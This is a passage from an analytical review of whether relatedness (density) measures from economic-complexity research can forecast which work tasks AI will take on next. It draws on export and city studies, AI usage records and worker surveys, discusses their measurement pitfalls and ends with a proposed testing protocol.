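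Hidalgo and Stojkoski tested the model on world trade, payrolls in US cities and employment in Brazilian regions, over five-year periods. Density had a positive effect in all three, but it added very little to forecasts based only on an activity's earlier specialization. After removing fixed differences between places, activities and periods, they found that adding density and its interactions raised the explained share of the remaining variation from 70.7% to 70.9% for trade, from 6.2% to 6.3% for US cities, and from 52.5% to 53.1% for Brazil.

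### How much density adds to simple forecasts

There are several easy ways to predict entry without relatedness. Countries that export many products tend to add more new ones. Countries are also more likely to start exporting a product that many others already export. A country with an RCA of 0.2 in a product is closer to the threshold than one with an RCA of zero.

Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning*, compared density with rules of this kind, using 169 countries and 5,053 products. They trained each method on some countries and tested it on the others. The task was to predict which products with an RCA below 0.25 would have an RCA of at least 1 five years later. One simple rule ranked these products by their current RCA. Among the 1,000 most confident predictions, this rule was right more than twice as often as density.

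Tacchella and colleagues also tested the density formula with random proximities. When they ranked all countries' candidate products together, random proximities did almost as well as real ones, because a country that exports many products gets a high density for every candidate whatever the proximities are, and such countries do add more products. When they ranked candidates within each country, which removes this advantage, the real proximities did much better than random ones but still no better than current RCA.

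Tacchella and colleagues blame the data rather than the idea of relatedness. They had only 169 countries from which to estimate how often each of nearly 13 million pairs of products occurs together. Similarity between the products' written descriptions did better than co-occurrence in the combined rankings, and better than current RCA. Boosted decision trees, a machine learning method that builds a series of branching rules, each correcting the errors of the ones before, did best. These rules can use combinations of products, whereas density only adds up pairs. The trees' top 1,000 predictions were either 3.5 or 4.5 times as accurate as density's, because the paper gives the improvement as both "3.5 times" and "+350%".

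Density itself may work well if the proximities are good enough. *Which products activate a product?* (2022) describes a product map derived from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Density on this map gave better forecasts than the forest did. But a forest needs many past entries to learn from, so this method can't be used with a short record.

Li and Neffke found a more modest but more consistent benefit from density. They tested 32,480 versions of it on 415 industries in 927 US cities, always scoring the predictions on data they had kept out of the fitting. Their baseline used the size of the city and the industry and, for growth, how large the industry already was in that city. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each model explained:

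| Model | Size of local industries | Growth, 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without density | 0.666 | 0.060 |
| Original product-space formula, proximities from countries | 0.685 | 0.062 |
| Original product-space formula, proximities from cities | 0.704 | 0.067 |
| Best version for predicting size | 0.770 | 0.063 |
| Best version for predicting growth | 0.710 | 0.076 |

The median version improved on the baseline by only 2% to 3%. The best versions did clearly better, but a forecaster has to choose a version before seeing the results, and the one that best predicted size was unremarkable at predicting growth. All the versions were far better at predicting where industries already were than where they would grow.

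Density can measure either how many related industries a city has or how large they are. When Li and Neffke put both measures in the same model, only size consistently helped prediction. A forecaster who marks each task only as in or out of the AI task set would discard this kind of information.

Li and Neffke also tried to predict which local industries would take off, meaning that their RCA would rise from below 0.25 in 2011 to above 1 in 2019. On average, 2.68% did, compared with 3.36% of those that looked most undersized given the related activity around them. Industries that looked too large for their city very rarely took off, so the method was better at identifying industries that would not take off than ones that would. They suggest this is because, if an industry is small in a city that seems ideal for it, something else is probably holding it back. The same could apply to a task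 that people still do long after AI has taken over similar ones, perhaps because the law requires a human signature.

The fixed effects in the programming study partly answer the objection that density only picks up common skills and diversified cities, since density still matters after allowing for both. But estimating them requires knowing how many skills each city entered by 2023, which nobody could have known in 2018. The results are therefore good evidence that relatedness has an effect, but much weaker evidence that a forecast made in 2018 would have been accurate.

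Relatedness can also predict better when combined with another signal. In *Scarce or Missed Opportunities?*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made two lists for each of 105 countries in each year: the 20 candidate products with the highest density, and the 20 most common among countries with similar exports. Within ten years, countries entered 11.8% of the products on neither list, 24.6% of those only on the density list, 27.8% of those only on the similar-countries list, and 33.2% of those on both. The second list may have done well partly because products common among similar countries tend to be common everywhere.

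### Conditions that AI may not meet

All of these studies compared many units. When some cities enter a skill and others don't, a researcher can hold the skill constant and test whether density affected which cities entered it. If we treat AI as a single worker with one task set, it enters each task only once. There is no second AI with a different starting point to show whether it entered a task early because the task was related to those it already did or because the task was easy. Models from different companies could serve as separate units, but they are probably far less independent than cities because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

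The records also covered long periods of slow change. Lee and colleagues' export data go back to 1962, and most of the tests allowed at least five years for an entry. Tacchella and colleagues note that a country's exports change only slightly from year to year. This slow change is partly why current RCA was so hard to beat, but it also kept density scores from going out of date before the forecast period ended. Claude's part in Anthropic's research, by contrast, grew so fast in 2026 that a forecaster there would have had to recalculate density every few weeks, with very little history to test it against.

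Learning is also expensive for workers, firms and regions. A city that wants more machine learning developers has to attract or train them one by one, so what its developers already know matters a great deal. But an AI company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. It can also pay for training on a task that is valuable but unlike anything its models do well, which violates the assumption in Hidalgo and Stojkoski's derivation that money goes back into the activity that earned it.

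Firms that use AI resemble the workers, firms and regions in earlier relatedness studies more than AI itself does. There are many of them, they start with different tasks, and each has to spend time and money to fit AI into its work. Density may therefore predict which task a firm gives to AI next better than it predicts what AI will become able to do.

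## How the spread of AI across tasks is recorded

To test a forecast of which tasks AI will enter next, a researcher needs to know which tasks it has already entered and when. Countries publish export figures every year, but nobody publishes equivalent records of AI's spread across tasks. Researchers have to rely on AI companies' usage logs or workers' own reports, and these sources conflict on many points.

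### Matching chats to tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index, which Handa and colleagues started in February 2025, tracks AI use through conversations with Claude. A model matches each conversation in a sample to an O*NET task. A conversation in which someone asks what is wrong with a program would probably be matched to modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in November 2025, with 6% of conversations. Adding up the conversations for the tasks in each group of occupations gives that group's share of all use.

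Anthropic published further releases of the index in March and September 2025 and in January, March and June 2026. Its page for the index lists June 26 as the latest update. Since September 2025 the index has also covered the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. For its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million chats and a million API records from one week in November. An API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so the model that classifies it often has less context.

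The index sets a low bar for use, counting a task as soon as it appears in the data. By this measure, 36% of jobs had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks in the early data, and 49% did by November 2025. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that the figure had barely changed by February, and that almost every task in the new sample had appeared in an earlier one. The figure is cumulative across reports, so it cannot fall even if people try AI on a task for a while and then give up. Tasks that Claude did badly also count, and Claude rated its own work as successful in only 67% of the November chats and 49% of the API records.

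The Open Source Economic Index finds far less depth of AI use, meaning that AI reaches a smaller share of each occupation's tasks. Any measure of depth depends heavily on how many conversations it covers and how often a task must appear before it counts. With ten times as many conversations, more rare tasks would appear, and occupations would look more deeply affected even if nobody worked differently.

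Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI have made similar records. Tomlinson and colleagues matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to O*NET's intermediate work activities. Bick, Blandin and colleagues explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that one Copilot conversation can count towards several activities, with its weight divided equally between them. Chatterji and colleagues classified each ChatGPT message separately, using the ten messages before it as context. So a spreadsheet fix that takes twenty messages in one conversation counts twenty times in the ChatGPT data and once in the Copilot data.

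### What a share of chats measures

Bick and colleagues write a task's share of chats as:

share of chats = (ω × a × n) ÷ all chats

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats it takes to help with the task once. A forecaster mostly wants to know a. If workers are equally likely to use AI for two tasks, but one makes up five times as much of all work and takes two chats rather than one, that task will have ten times the share of chats. Like RCA, shares of chats wouldn't change if people doubled their use of AI for every task.

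The classifier can also pick the wrong task because O*NET tasks usually combine an activity with a purpose, and the purpose depends on the person's job, which the classifier typically can't see. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analyzing data for a research project. In O*NET, that belongs under researching topics in one's area of expertise, but a classifier may well choose analyzing data to identify trends, which isn't listed as a task of economics professors.

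A few generic activities account for a large share of chats. Designing computer systems or applications makes up 16.7% of Anthropic's data, and gathering information makes up 23.2% of Microsoft's. Editing written materials makes up 15.1% of the ChatGPT data, although only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. Most people who edit do it as part of a larger task, such as writing a report or drafting a legal document, and O*NET lists only the larger task.

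In a June report, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions. Managers made up 23% of these users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than management. Some managers may also get help with management by asking Claude to edit a document or check a spreadsheet. Either way, using management's share of sessions to measure AI use among managers would greatly underestimate it.

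Bick and colleagues emphasize that task shares in the chat records correlate weakly with those in their own survey (0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot), but a handful of very large generic tasks account for most of the disagreement. When they compare only the rankings, the correlations rise to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.35, and those between pairs of chat records are between 0.62 and 0.69. Forecasting the order in which tasks are automated requires rankings more than exact shares, so the chat records are more useful for this purpose than one would judge from the correlations between shares. However, they rank tasks by how many chats they generate, not by how likely workers are to use AI for them.

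### Asking workers

Bick and colleagues avoid the matching problem by starting from the worker's occupation. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 with about 5,000 respondents in each wave. In August and November 2025 and February and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important detailed work activities for their occupation. They asked which of these activities the worker did, and then which of those the worker regularly used generative AI for. This gives a direct estimate of a, the share of workers doing a task who use AI for it.

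AI adoption has been described as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, as do about 40% of tasks, but only 2.8% of tasks have rates above 50%. Reading documents to gather technical information has the highest rate, at 61.3%, just ahead of preparing research reports. Even in occupations where most people use AI, such as software development at 78.8%, they use it for only some parts of the job.

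Bick and colleagues report that exposure scores explain 5% to 53% of this variation across occupations, depending on the score, although their chart shows only 0.6% for a score from 2018. Across tasks, the range is 7% to 44%. These figures are for average rates. Predicting whether a particular worker uses AI for a particular task is much harder. Knowing the task explains about 11% of that variation, and knowing both the task and the person explains 44%.

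Whether a task is done with AI seems to depend a lot on who does it. Bick and colleagues suggest that people learn to use AI on one task and then try it on others. To test this, they compared people whose other tasks often involve AI to people whose other tasks involve it less often. They estimate that a 10-point rise in a worker's AI use on other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5.4 to 7.0 points. The estimate assumes that people keen on AI don't end up with different tasks from their colleagues, which is doubtful, and there are too few data to compare people within narrow occupations. If the estimate is right, AI use can spread between two tasks because the same people do both. In a law firm, for example, it might spread from report writing to contract review even if the two tasks don't require similar abilities from the AI.

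The survey also misses tasks that have been fully automated, because it covers tasks that people do. If a firm hands all its invoice processing to software, its workers no longer process invoices, and the task drops out of the firm's answers instead of counting as 100% AI use. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that workers may also not notice AI that runs inside other programs. The survey therefore records augmentation much better than automation.

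Some of the rates are also very imprecise, because Bick and colleagues include any task with at least 20 answers. If 14% of all workers doing a task used AI for it, a sample of 20 would still contain no users about one time in twenty. This may explain why some of the ten tasks with a rate of zero, such as recording service or repair activities, seem like tasks a chatbot could help with. Small samples may also help explain why 60.7% of construction equipment operators appear to use AI at work.

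### What agent logs add

People often hand agents a whole piece of work instead of asking a question, so agent logs are closer to a record of automation. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025, mainly for programming. They compared people with individual accounts, people with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI staff.

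The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up about 20% of users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. These user categories don't capture all of the spread between tasks. Johnston and colleagues classify each person by the kind of request they make most often, so a developer who starts using Codex to draft contracts is still counted as a developer unless those requests become the most frequent. Their "non-developer" group also includes people who mainly use Codex for hobbies or their own finances, which isn't evidence of AI entering anyone's job.

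Requests have also become larger. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose about twelvefold, from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests, in a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share includes requests that Codex didn't finish. A user needs only one large request in a month to be counted, so heavier use alone would raise the share. But heavier use alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise in five months, and people have probably become much more willing to hand over long tasks.

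The study's most useful evidence for the order in which AI spread across tasks is its record of OpenAI's own departments. By January 2026, engineers were already getting more than half of their AI output from Codex rather than ChatGPT, while the share in legal and recruiting was close to zero. The share in those two departments reached about 20% by early April, then rose to 75% within a month. But these figures measure a move from one AI product to another, so OpenAI lawyers who had been asking ChatGPT about contracts since 2025 would show up as adopting Codex in April. OpenAI was also running training sessions at the time, which may explain the timing as much as any improvement in what Codex could do.

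Outside OpenAI, whether agents have entered legal work depends on how we average their use. In organizations where Johnston and colleagues know people's job titles, Codex produces 1.9% of the average legal user's AI output but 17.6% of the output of all legal users combined, because a few lawyers use it heavily and most don't use it at all. With a threshold of 10%, legal work would be in the AI task set by the second figure but well outside it by the first.

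The Codex data also can't be compared directly with O*NET, because Johnston and colleagues use their own categories, such as code validation and data analysis. To calculate a density from these data, a researcher would first have to match those categories to O*NET, which brings back some of the problems of classifying chats.

### The order so far

The usage records can be put in rough date order:

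| When | What had changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Coding is already the largest use of Claude chats; education has 9% and science 6% | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Education reaches 12% of chats and science 7%; business and finance falls from 6% to 3% | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Education reaches 15% of chats; office and administrative work reaches 13% of API records, up 3 points since August | Anthropic |
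| January 2026 | OpenAI's engineers get more than half of their AI output from Codex; legal and recruiting staff get almost none | Johnston and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Sales outreach and automated trading have at least doubled their shares of API records since November | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Codex goes from about 20% to 75% of AI output in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments | Johnston and colleagues |

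Software comes first in every log, and the order after that depends on the product. Chat use spread into teaching and coursework, API use into office routines and sales, and Codex use into other departments of a company whose engineers already had it. Each step comes from a different group of users, so the table does not show a single path from coding to education to office work to law.

Reports mention the three candidates from the start, software testing, financial modeling and contract review, in the predicted order, but AI use for any of them may have started much earlier. Testing and quality assurance was among the heavily used API tasks in November 2025. Corporate financial analysis and modeling was a distinct group of requests in Anthropic's February 2026 data. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company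 was processing more contracts as agents spread through it. In the survey, about half of the workers who research laws and precedents already use AI to do it, so people were using AI for some legal work well before OpenAI's legal department began using agents.

The logs and the survey differ most clearly on clerical work. Office and administrative tasks are prominent in the API data, and Anthropic estimates that Claude could successfully do much of what data entry workers spend their day on. Yet in the survey, only 26.7% of data entry workers and 7.6% of receptionists use AI at work. Both sources could be right, because a company can build Claude into its invoicing system without giving it to the people who used to type in the invoices. Management is more prominent in the survey than in the logs. In the survey, 79.7% of chief executives say they use AI at work, and directing an organization's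 operations is the most common AI-assisted activity, but that activity hardly appears in the chat records.

The ranking of tasks by adoption rate also changes rather little across the survey's waves. Adoption rates in the November 2025 wave correlate with those in the other three at between 0.73 and 0.76, which is high given how few people answer about each task. This suggests that the data are reliable, but it leaves forecasters few changes to predict. It also fits the rival hypothesis fairly well, since AI use at work has grown since 2024 without much change in which tasks people use it for. Nine months may be too short to see a larger change.

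All these records also start late. When the index began, Claude was already in use for at least a quarter of the tasks in more than a third of jobs, so the index doesn't show which of those tasks came first. Those early additions to the AI task set might have been the most informative for testing relatedness, because the set was still small.

### Telling real entries from false ones

A task can appear in a usage record, or grow within it, for reasons unrelated to automation. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude chats and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students' winter break and partly to an influx of casual new users. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, 2026 as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each used about a week of data, and a sample from that week in April would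 have made tax preparation look like the next task AI would automate.

Following the same people over time removes most of the effect of new users. Wilmers and colleagues did this at Anthropic and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The rise can't be due to a different kind of employee joining the sample, although the same person's job may have changed in the meantime.

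Changes in the product are harder to deal with, because some of them bring real entries. The share of Claude chats that involved searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% after Anthropic added web search in March 2025. This is probably a true entry, because Claude could now do something it couldn't do before, even if the underlying model had not improved. But when programmers moved from Claude's chat website to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they took existing work with them. Claude Code also splits a job into many small API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks, so a project that once counted as one task might now appear as five, four of which could look new. Adding up use across all of a company's products would correct for the move, but not for the splitting.

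Privacy rules also create false entries. In its January report, Anthropic describes a filter that removes categories, such as a task within a country, with fewer than 15 conversations and 5 accounts. Suppose a minimum of 15 conversations applied to each task in a sample of a million, and a task's true share stayed at exactly 15 in a million. The task would have a roughly even chance of clearing the filter in each sample, and about a 98% chance of clearing it at least once in five samples. A cumulative count would then record an entry even though the task's share had not changed. This could account for some of the rise from 36% to 49% of jobs. The easiest safeguard is the double threshold used in the studies of exports and cities.

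The classifier can change too. Anthropic used a newer Claude model to classify its August 2025 data, and then checked the result with the older one. On the same conversations, the new model counted 49% as automated and the old one 45%. In November, with yet another model, the share fell 4 points to 45%. Anthropic interpreted this as a broad shift back towards augmentation, and it may have been. But the fall is the same size as the difference that changing the classifier had made three months earlier. (Anthropic's definition of automation is also looser than the one used here, since it includes conversations in which the user gives feedback as Claude works.)

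Forecasters should also be cautious about treating small changes in an occupation group's share as evidence of spread, because Anthropic's own figures for the same month can differ by two points or more. Its January report puts computer and mathematical tasks at 34% of November chats in one chapter and 36% in another. Its March report gives 35% for February, but also says the share had fallen by 18% since August, which would put it at about 30%, given August's 36%.

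The June 2026 release makes comparisons over long periods even harder. Anthropic switched from week-long samples to continuous sampling, and now counts chats together with sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work. These changes give a better picture of current use, but researchers can't simply combine the new figures with the old ones. To make the figures comparable, Anthropic would need to run one classifier over all of the samples, using the same products and minimum counts.

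The survey avoids most of these problems because it asks the same questions of a similar sample each time, but it is limited by its size. Bick and colleagues' main comparison of tasks and people uses 55,634 answers from four waves. That is roughly seven workers per wave for each of about 2,000 detailed activities, far too few to date AI's entry into an activity. For each of the 332 intermediate activities, it is about 42, enough to detect a rise from 5% to 40% but not one from 15% to 20%. So for now, a relatedness forecast could be tested against the survey only for broad activities and large changes.

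## Predicting a task's automation from similar tasks

The most direct way to apply relatedness to AI is to assume that machines will next take on tasks similar to the ones they already do. Several research groups have done something close to this, but they mostly used similarity to estimate what machines can do at one moment. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that ranks tasks by their relatedness to the tasks AI already does and checks the ranking against what AI took on later.

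### Rebuilding a job from related tasks

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations and concluded that 47% of US employment was at risk. In *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) asked what an occupation's probability means for its individual tasks. If a job is 87% automatable, each task might be 87% automatable, or machines might be able to do 87% of the tasks and none of the rest.

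They gave each task i a probability p(i) and looked for the values that made related tasks as alike as possible:

minimize the sum of |p(i) − p(k)| over all pairs of related tasks i and k

while keeping, for every job, the sum of share(i) × p(i) within 1% of the job's Frey–Osborne probability

Here share(i) is the estimated fraction of working time spent on task i, and O*NET determines which tasks are related. In the solution, nearly every task had a probability of 0 or 1, and the probabilities of related tasks differed by 9.3 percentage points on average.

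To check the method, Brandes and Wattenhofer hid one job at a time. They solved the problem for the remaining jobs, then gave each hidden task the average probability of the related tasks in those jobs. They combined these averages into a new probability for the hidden job. Most tasks kept nearly the same value, and the average change was less than 20 percentage points. Since nearly all the values were 0 or 1, giving every task the overall average could have produced an average error of up to 50 points. So the related tasks probably contained some information about the hidden ones.

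But a few jobs' scores changed drastically. Compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9.1%, and first-line supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6% to 83%. A gap this large could come from an error in the job's original score, in the scores of related jobs, or in O*NET's list of which tasks are related, and the method doesn't show which. Brandes and Wattenhofer preferred their own figure for the managers because similar tasks didn't look automatable to them, but they acknowledged that this comparison resembles their method and might therefore be biased. For the supervisors, they thought the correct figure was somewhere between the two.

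The original scores were part of the problem. Frey and Osborne gave computer programmers a 48% chance of automation and developers of software applications 4%, although O*NET lists many of their tasks as related. Their scoring method also made the test easier than it looks. They labeled 70 jobs by hand and calculated the rest from how close each job was to those 70 on nine characteristics, such as originality and manual dexterity, so similar jobs tended to get similar scores. A method based on related tasks would therefore recover those scores fairly well even if they were wrong about automation.

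The method also produced some odd results for individual tasks. To account for the judges' score of 40%, it gave "Write decisions on cases" a probability of 1, but gave researching legal issues and writing opinions on them 0. When Brandes and Wattenhofer hid the compensation managers' job, the probability for compiling statistical reports on personnel fell from 1 to 0. Bick and colleagues found that by 2026 preparing research reports was among the tasks with the most AI use, so the related tasks were probably a poor guide in this case.

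Later researchers have reused the Frey–Osborne scores to decide what machines will take over first. In their simulation of occupational mobility, Lee and colleagues removed skills from the labor market one by one, starting with those most strongly associated with high scores. They assumed this order and didn't test it.

### Inheriting AI's abilities from a more general activity

In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) arranged work activities in a hierarchy. They split O*NET's tasks into pairs of a verb and an object, so that acquiring, distributing and storing supplies became three activities. They placed the resulting 15,989 distinct activities under more general ones, largely according to what the verbs mean. They assumed that an activity usually inherits AI applicability from the general activity above it. For example, if AI can write, it can probably write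 reports and emails. Evidence about a particular activity can override the inherited value. In their example, AI is much less suitable for writing deeply personal love letters.

Sorting 13,275 AI applications into the tree shows where people already use AI. The branch for creating various kinds of information has 222 specific activities, of which 99 had at least one application and 123 had none. Inheritance makes all 123 candidates for AI but doesn't rank them. Expressed as density, inheritance gives pairs of activities in the same branch a proximity of 1 and all other pairs 0, so each of the 123 has the same density, 99 ÷ 221 = 0.45. To rank them, a forecaster would need smaller branches or a measure of how close two activities in the same branch are.

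The same problem arises when a new ability appears. Cai and colleagues imagine a robot that can put clothes on someone. Their tree lists patients, children, shop mannequins and cadavers as candidates for it to dress. This list is useful to a company that makes such a robot, but a mannequin is surely easier to dress than a struggling two-year-old, and the tree doesn't record such differences in difficulty.

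They also used the applications' launch dates to see how coverage changed. In 2016 there were 11 applications, covering 0.2% of activities. By 2021 there were 629, covering 2.4%. From 2022 to 2024 the number of applications grew sixfold, to 12,399, but coverage grew much less (the paper says both that it grew by a factor of 1.2 and that it more than doubled). Most new applications were therefore for activities that already had some. This is a reason for caution about density, because success in one activity may attract more developers to the same activity rather than to related ones.

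These launch dates would allow a real test. A researcher could take the activities that had no application at the end of 2022, score each by how many other activities in its branch already had one, and check which gained an application by the end of 2024. Cai and colleagues leave testing their predictions to future work.

### Comparing tasks with what people have built agents to do

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) used evidence closer to automation in *Who Delegates to AI?*. People who set up AI agents often write "skills", files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work. Many publish them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Lee, Cheon and Kim started with about 3.8 million such files from July 2026 and kept 887,568 distinct, work-related descriptions in English. They used text embeddings to compare each description with each of about 18,000 O*NET tasks.

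Their Agentic Adoption Index averages these similarities for each task, and then averages the tasks in each occupation:

score(t) = (sum of sim(t,s) over all skills s) ÷ (number of skills)

index(j) = sum of w(j,t) × score(t) over all tasks t in occupation j

The weight w(j,t) is the task's importance to the occupation, and the weights for each occupation add up to 1.

Like density, the task score adds up how close a candidate is to everything already present. Density divides this sum by the candidate's total proximity to all activities, so a task with a single weak link can get the highest possible density. The task score instead divides by the number of skills, so a task that is only slightly similar to them gets a low score.

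Another weakness of this average is that it compares every task with the same blend of skills. Because Lee, Cheon and Kim scale every embedding to the same length, averaging a task's similarity to all the skills gives the same result as averaging the skills' embeddings first and comparing the task with that average. The blend includes code review, marketing and everything else that people publish. A new skill that fits a task perfectly raises the task's score by only about a millionth. For forecasting, similarity to the few closest skills would probably work better.

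Computer programmers have the highest score, at 0.191, followed by software testers at 0.187 and management analysts at 0.185. Oral surgeons have the lowest, at 0.041. Lee, Cheon and Kim found much the same pattern when they used about 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace.

The index has a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of how suitable tasks are for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 0.47 with a common exposure score, and 0.26 with observed Claude use. Lee, Cheon and Kim suggest that people make the effort to set up an agent only where the technology works, while trying a chatbot takes almost none. But the Claude measure is at or near zero for half of all occupations, which makes them hard to rank and may partly explain the low correlation.

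They also compared the half of occupations with the highest index scores to those that Frey and Osborne considered high-risk. The number of occupations in both groups divided by the number in either was 0.33, which is about what we would expect from two unrelated groups that each contained half of the occupations. The 2013 ranking therefore seems to have been no better than chance at identifying where people would build agents.

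The index describes a single month, so it isn't yet a forecast. A task can score highly because agents already do it or because it only resembles what they do. Testers' high score, for example, doesn't show whether testing is next or has already entered the AI task set. Skill files also show what people wanted agents to do, not whether the agents succeeded, and the people who publish them are mostly technically skilled early adopters. Similar wording can also mislead. If many people published skills for writing roof inspection reports, the score for inspecting roofs would go up even if no agent had inspected one.

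To turn the index into a forecast, a researcher would have to exclude the tasks agents already do, record the scores of the rest, and see which of those people build agents for over the following year.

### How to test a relatedness forecast

The closest published studies don't fully test whether relatedness between tasks predicts which ones AI automates next. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that countries tend to move into AI research topics related to those they already specialize in. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) calculates the density of AI-related products that countries don't yet specialize in exporting. Both use relatedness in the usual way, but to study countries rather than the tasks AI performs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) ranks individual tasks and compares the rankings with Claude use, but it uses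 exposure ratings rather than relatedness and doesn't predict later changes.

A full test could go like this:

1. Define entry with two thresholds. For example, a task is outside the AI task set if it accounts for fewer than 20 in a million chats, and enters if it later accounts for more than 100.
2. Fix the AI task set at a start date. Calculate proximities only from data that existed by then, so that the later entries can't influence them.
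3. Calculate the density of every task outside the set, leaving out its link to itself. Drop tasks that start between the two thresholds.
4. Rank the tasks by density and save the ranking.
5. At a later date, record which tasks have entered, using the same classifier, products and minimum counts as before.
6. Score the ranking, and score simpler rankings of the same tasks for comparison.

Most tasks account for very little AI use, so a small change in the thresholds could reclassify many of them. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) found that the median O*NET task made up only 0.006% of AI conversations. When Li and Neffke compared thousands of versions of density for cities, the definition of an industry's presence was among the choices that mattered most. A researcher should therefore either choose the thresholds in advance or report results for several.

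In an example of the scoring with invented numbers, six tasks start outside the AI task set, and two of them enter it within a year.

| Invented task | Density | Earlier use (chats per million) | Exposure | Entered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan software tests | 0.70 | 8 | 1 | yes |
| Train new users | 0.60 | 3 | 1 | no |
| Model a merger | 0.50 | 15 | 1 | yes |
| Review contracts | 0.40 | 12 | 1 | no |
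| Negotiate a lease | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Inspect a roof | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | no |

A common score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen task that entered ranks above a randomly chosen task that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. In the example, the two entrants and four other tasks make eight pairs to compare. Density ranks seven of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. Its only mistake is to rank training users above modeling a merger. Earlier use also gets seven right, but it ranks reviewing contracts above planning tests.

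Combining the two rankings helps because their mistakes differ. Adding each task's two ranks puts both entrants ahead of all the other tasks and raises the AUC to 1. So density can improve a forecast even when density alone is no better than a simple rule. But with only six tasks, a random order would put both entrants in the top two places one time in fifteen.

Exposure has an AUC of 0.75 in the example, but only because it correctly ranks the lease and the roof last. Among the four tasks with an exposure of 1, it is no better than guessing. Mouchel and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in real data. A widely used set of exposure scores from 2023 had an AUC of 0.766 for predicting which of 3,391 tasks people used Claude for, but only 0.543 among the 1,863 tasks scored as feasible. The 0.766 is partly circular, because Anthropic's measure of use counts a task only if it is feasible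 according to the same scores. A test of relatedness would need a record of entry that doesn't depend on any of the predictors.

Easy decisions like the roof can account for much of a high AUC. Someone who wants to know what comes next cares more about the top of the list, so a second useful score is the number of entrants among the 100 highest-ranked tasks. If 100 out of 2,000 candidates enter, a random ranking would have about five of them in its top 100. A ranking with 30 would have six times as many as chance, although 70 of its 100 predictions would still be wrong.

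Density should also have to improve on several simple predictors:

- How common the task is, since common tasks generate more chats and so tend to cross the threshold sooner.
- Earlier low-level use. This is the counterpart of a country's current RCA in a product, which did better than density in the export forecasts.
- Exposure. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that changes in exposure predicted which occupations use generative AI better than the level of exposure did, so a forecaster should try both.
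- Density with random proximities, which Li and Neffke used to check whether the real ones contained any information.

The exposure ratings have to date from before the test period. A 2026 model asked to rate tasks as they stood in 2024 may have been trained on text about what happened in between. The best evidence for relatedness would be that adding density to all these other predictors improves the forecast.

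### How similar tasks can produce false successes

A forecast could pass this test even if AI's abilities didn't spread between related tasks. For example, the model that sorts chats into tasks might mistake 1% of chats about writing code for chats about planning tests. If coding grows from 1,000 to 11,000 chats per million, these errors alone would raise test planning from 10 to 110. Test planning would then cross both thresholds even if nobody had used AI for it. Because a model is most likely to confuse similar tasks, the false entry would appear where a relatedness forecast predicts a new one.

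Classification errors are frequent enough to matter. In Handa and colleagues' study, people who checked the labels a model had given to Claude chats judged 95.3% acceptable at the broadest level but only 86% at the level of individual O*NET tasks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which classified 177,000 software tools made for AI agents, used a harder check in which people chose the category themselves. They agreed with the model on 74% of tools even at the broadest level, and at lower levels two AI models agreed with each other less than 70% of the time.

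Using a second model to check the first may not be enough. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), two models rated the exposure of the same 18,169 tasks on a four-level scale, and one tended to give middling ratings where the other gave extreme ones. A better safeguard is to have people label a sample of chats from scratch, estimate how often each task's chats are assigned to the wrong task, and disregard any entry that such errors could explain. Repeating the forecast with proximities from job moves would also help, because they don't depend on how O*NET words its tasks.

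Duplicate tasks also make forecasting look easier than it is. O*NET lists some tasks twice, such as one on storing and retrieving data that appears under both developers and testers. If the classifier at first assigns most chats about this task to the developers' copy and later assigns more to the testers' copy, the testers' copy will seem to enter the AI task set. A relatedness forecast would get this right without predicting any new automation. Exact copies are easy to merge, and in Mouchel and colleagues' data only 2.26% of distinct task descriptions belong to more than one occupation.

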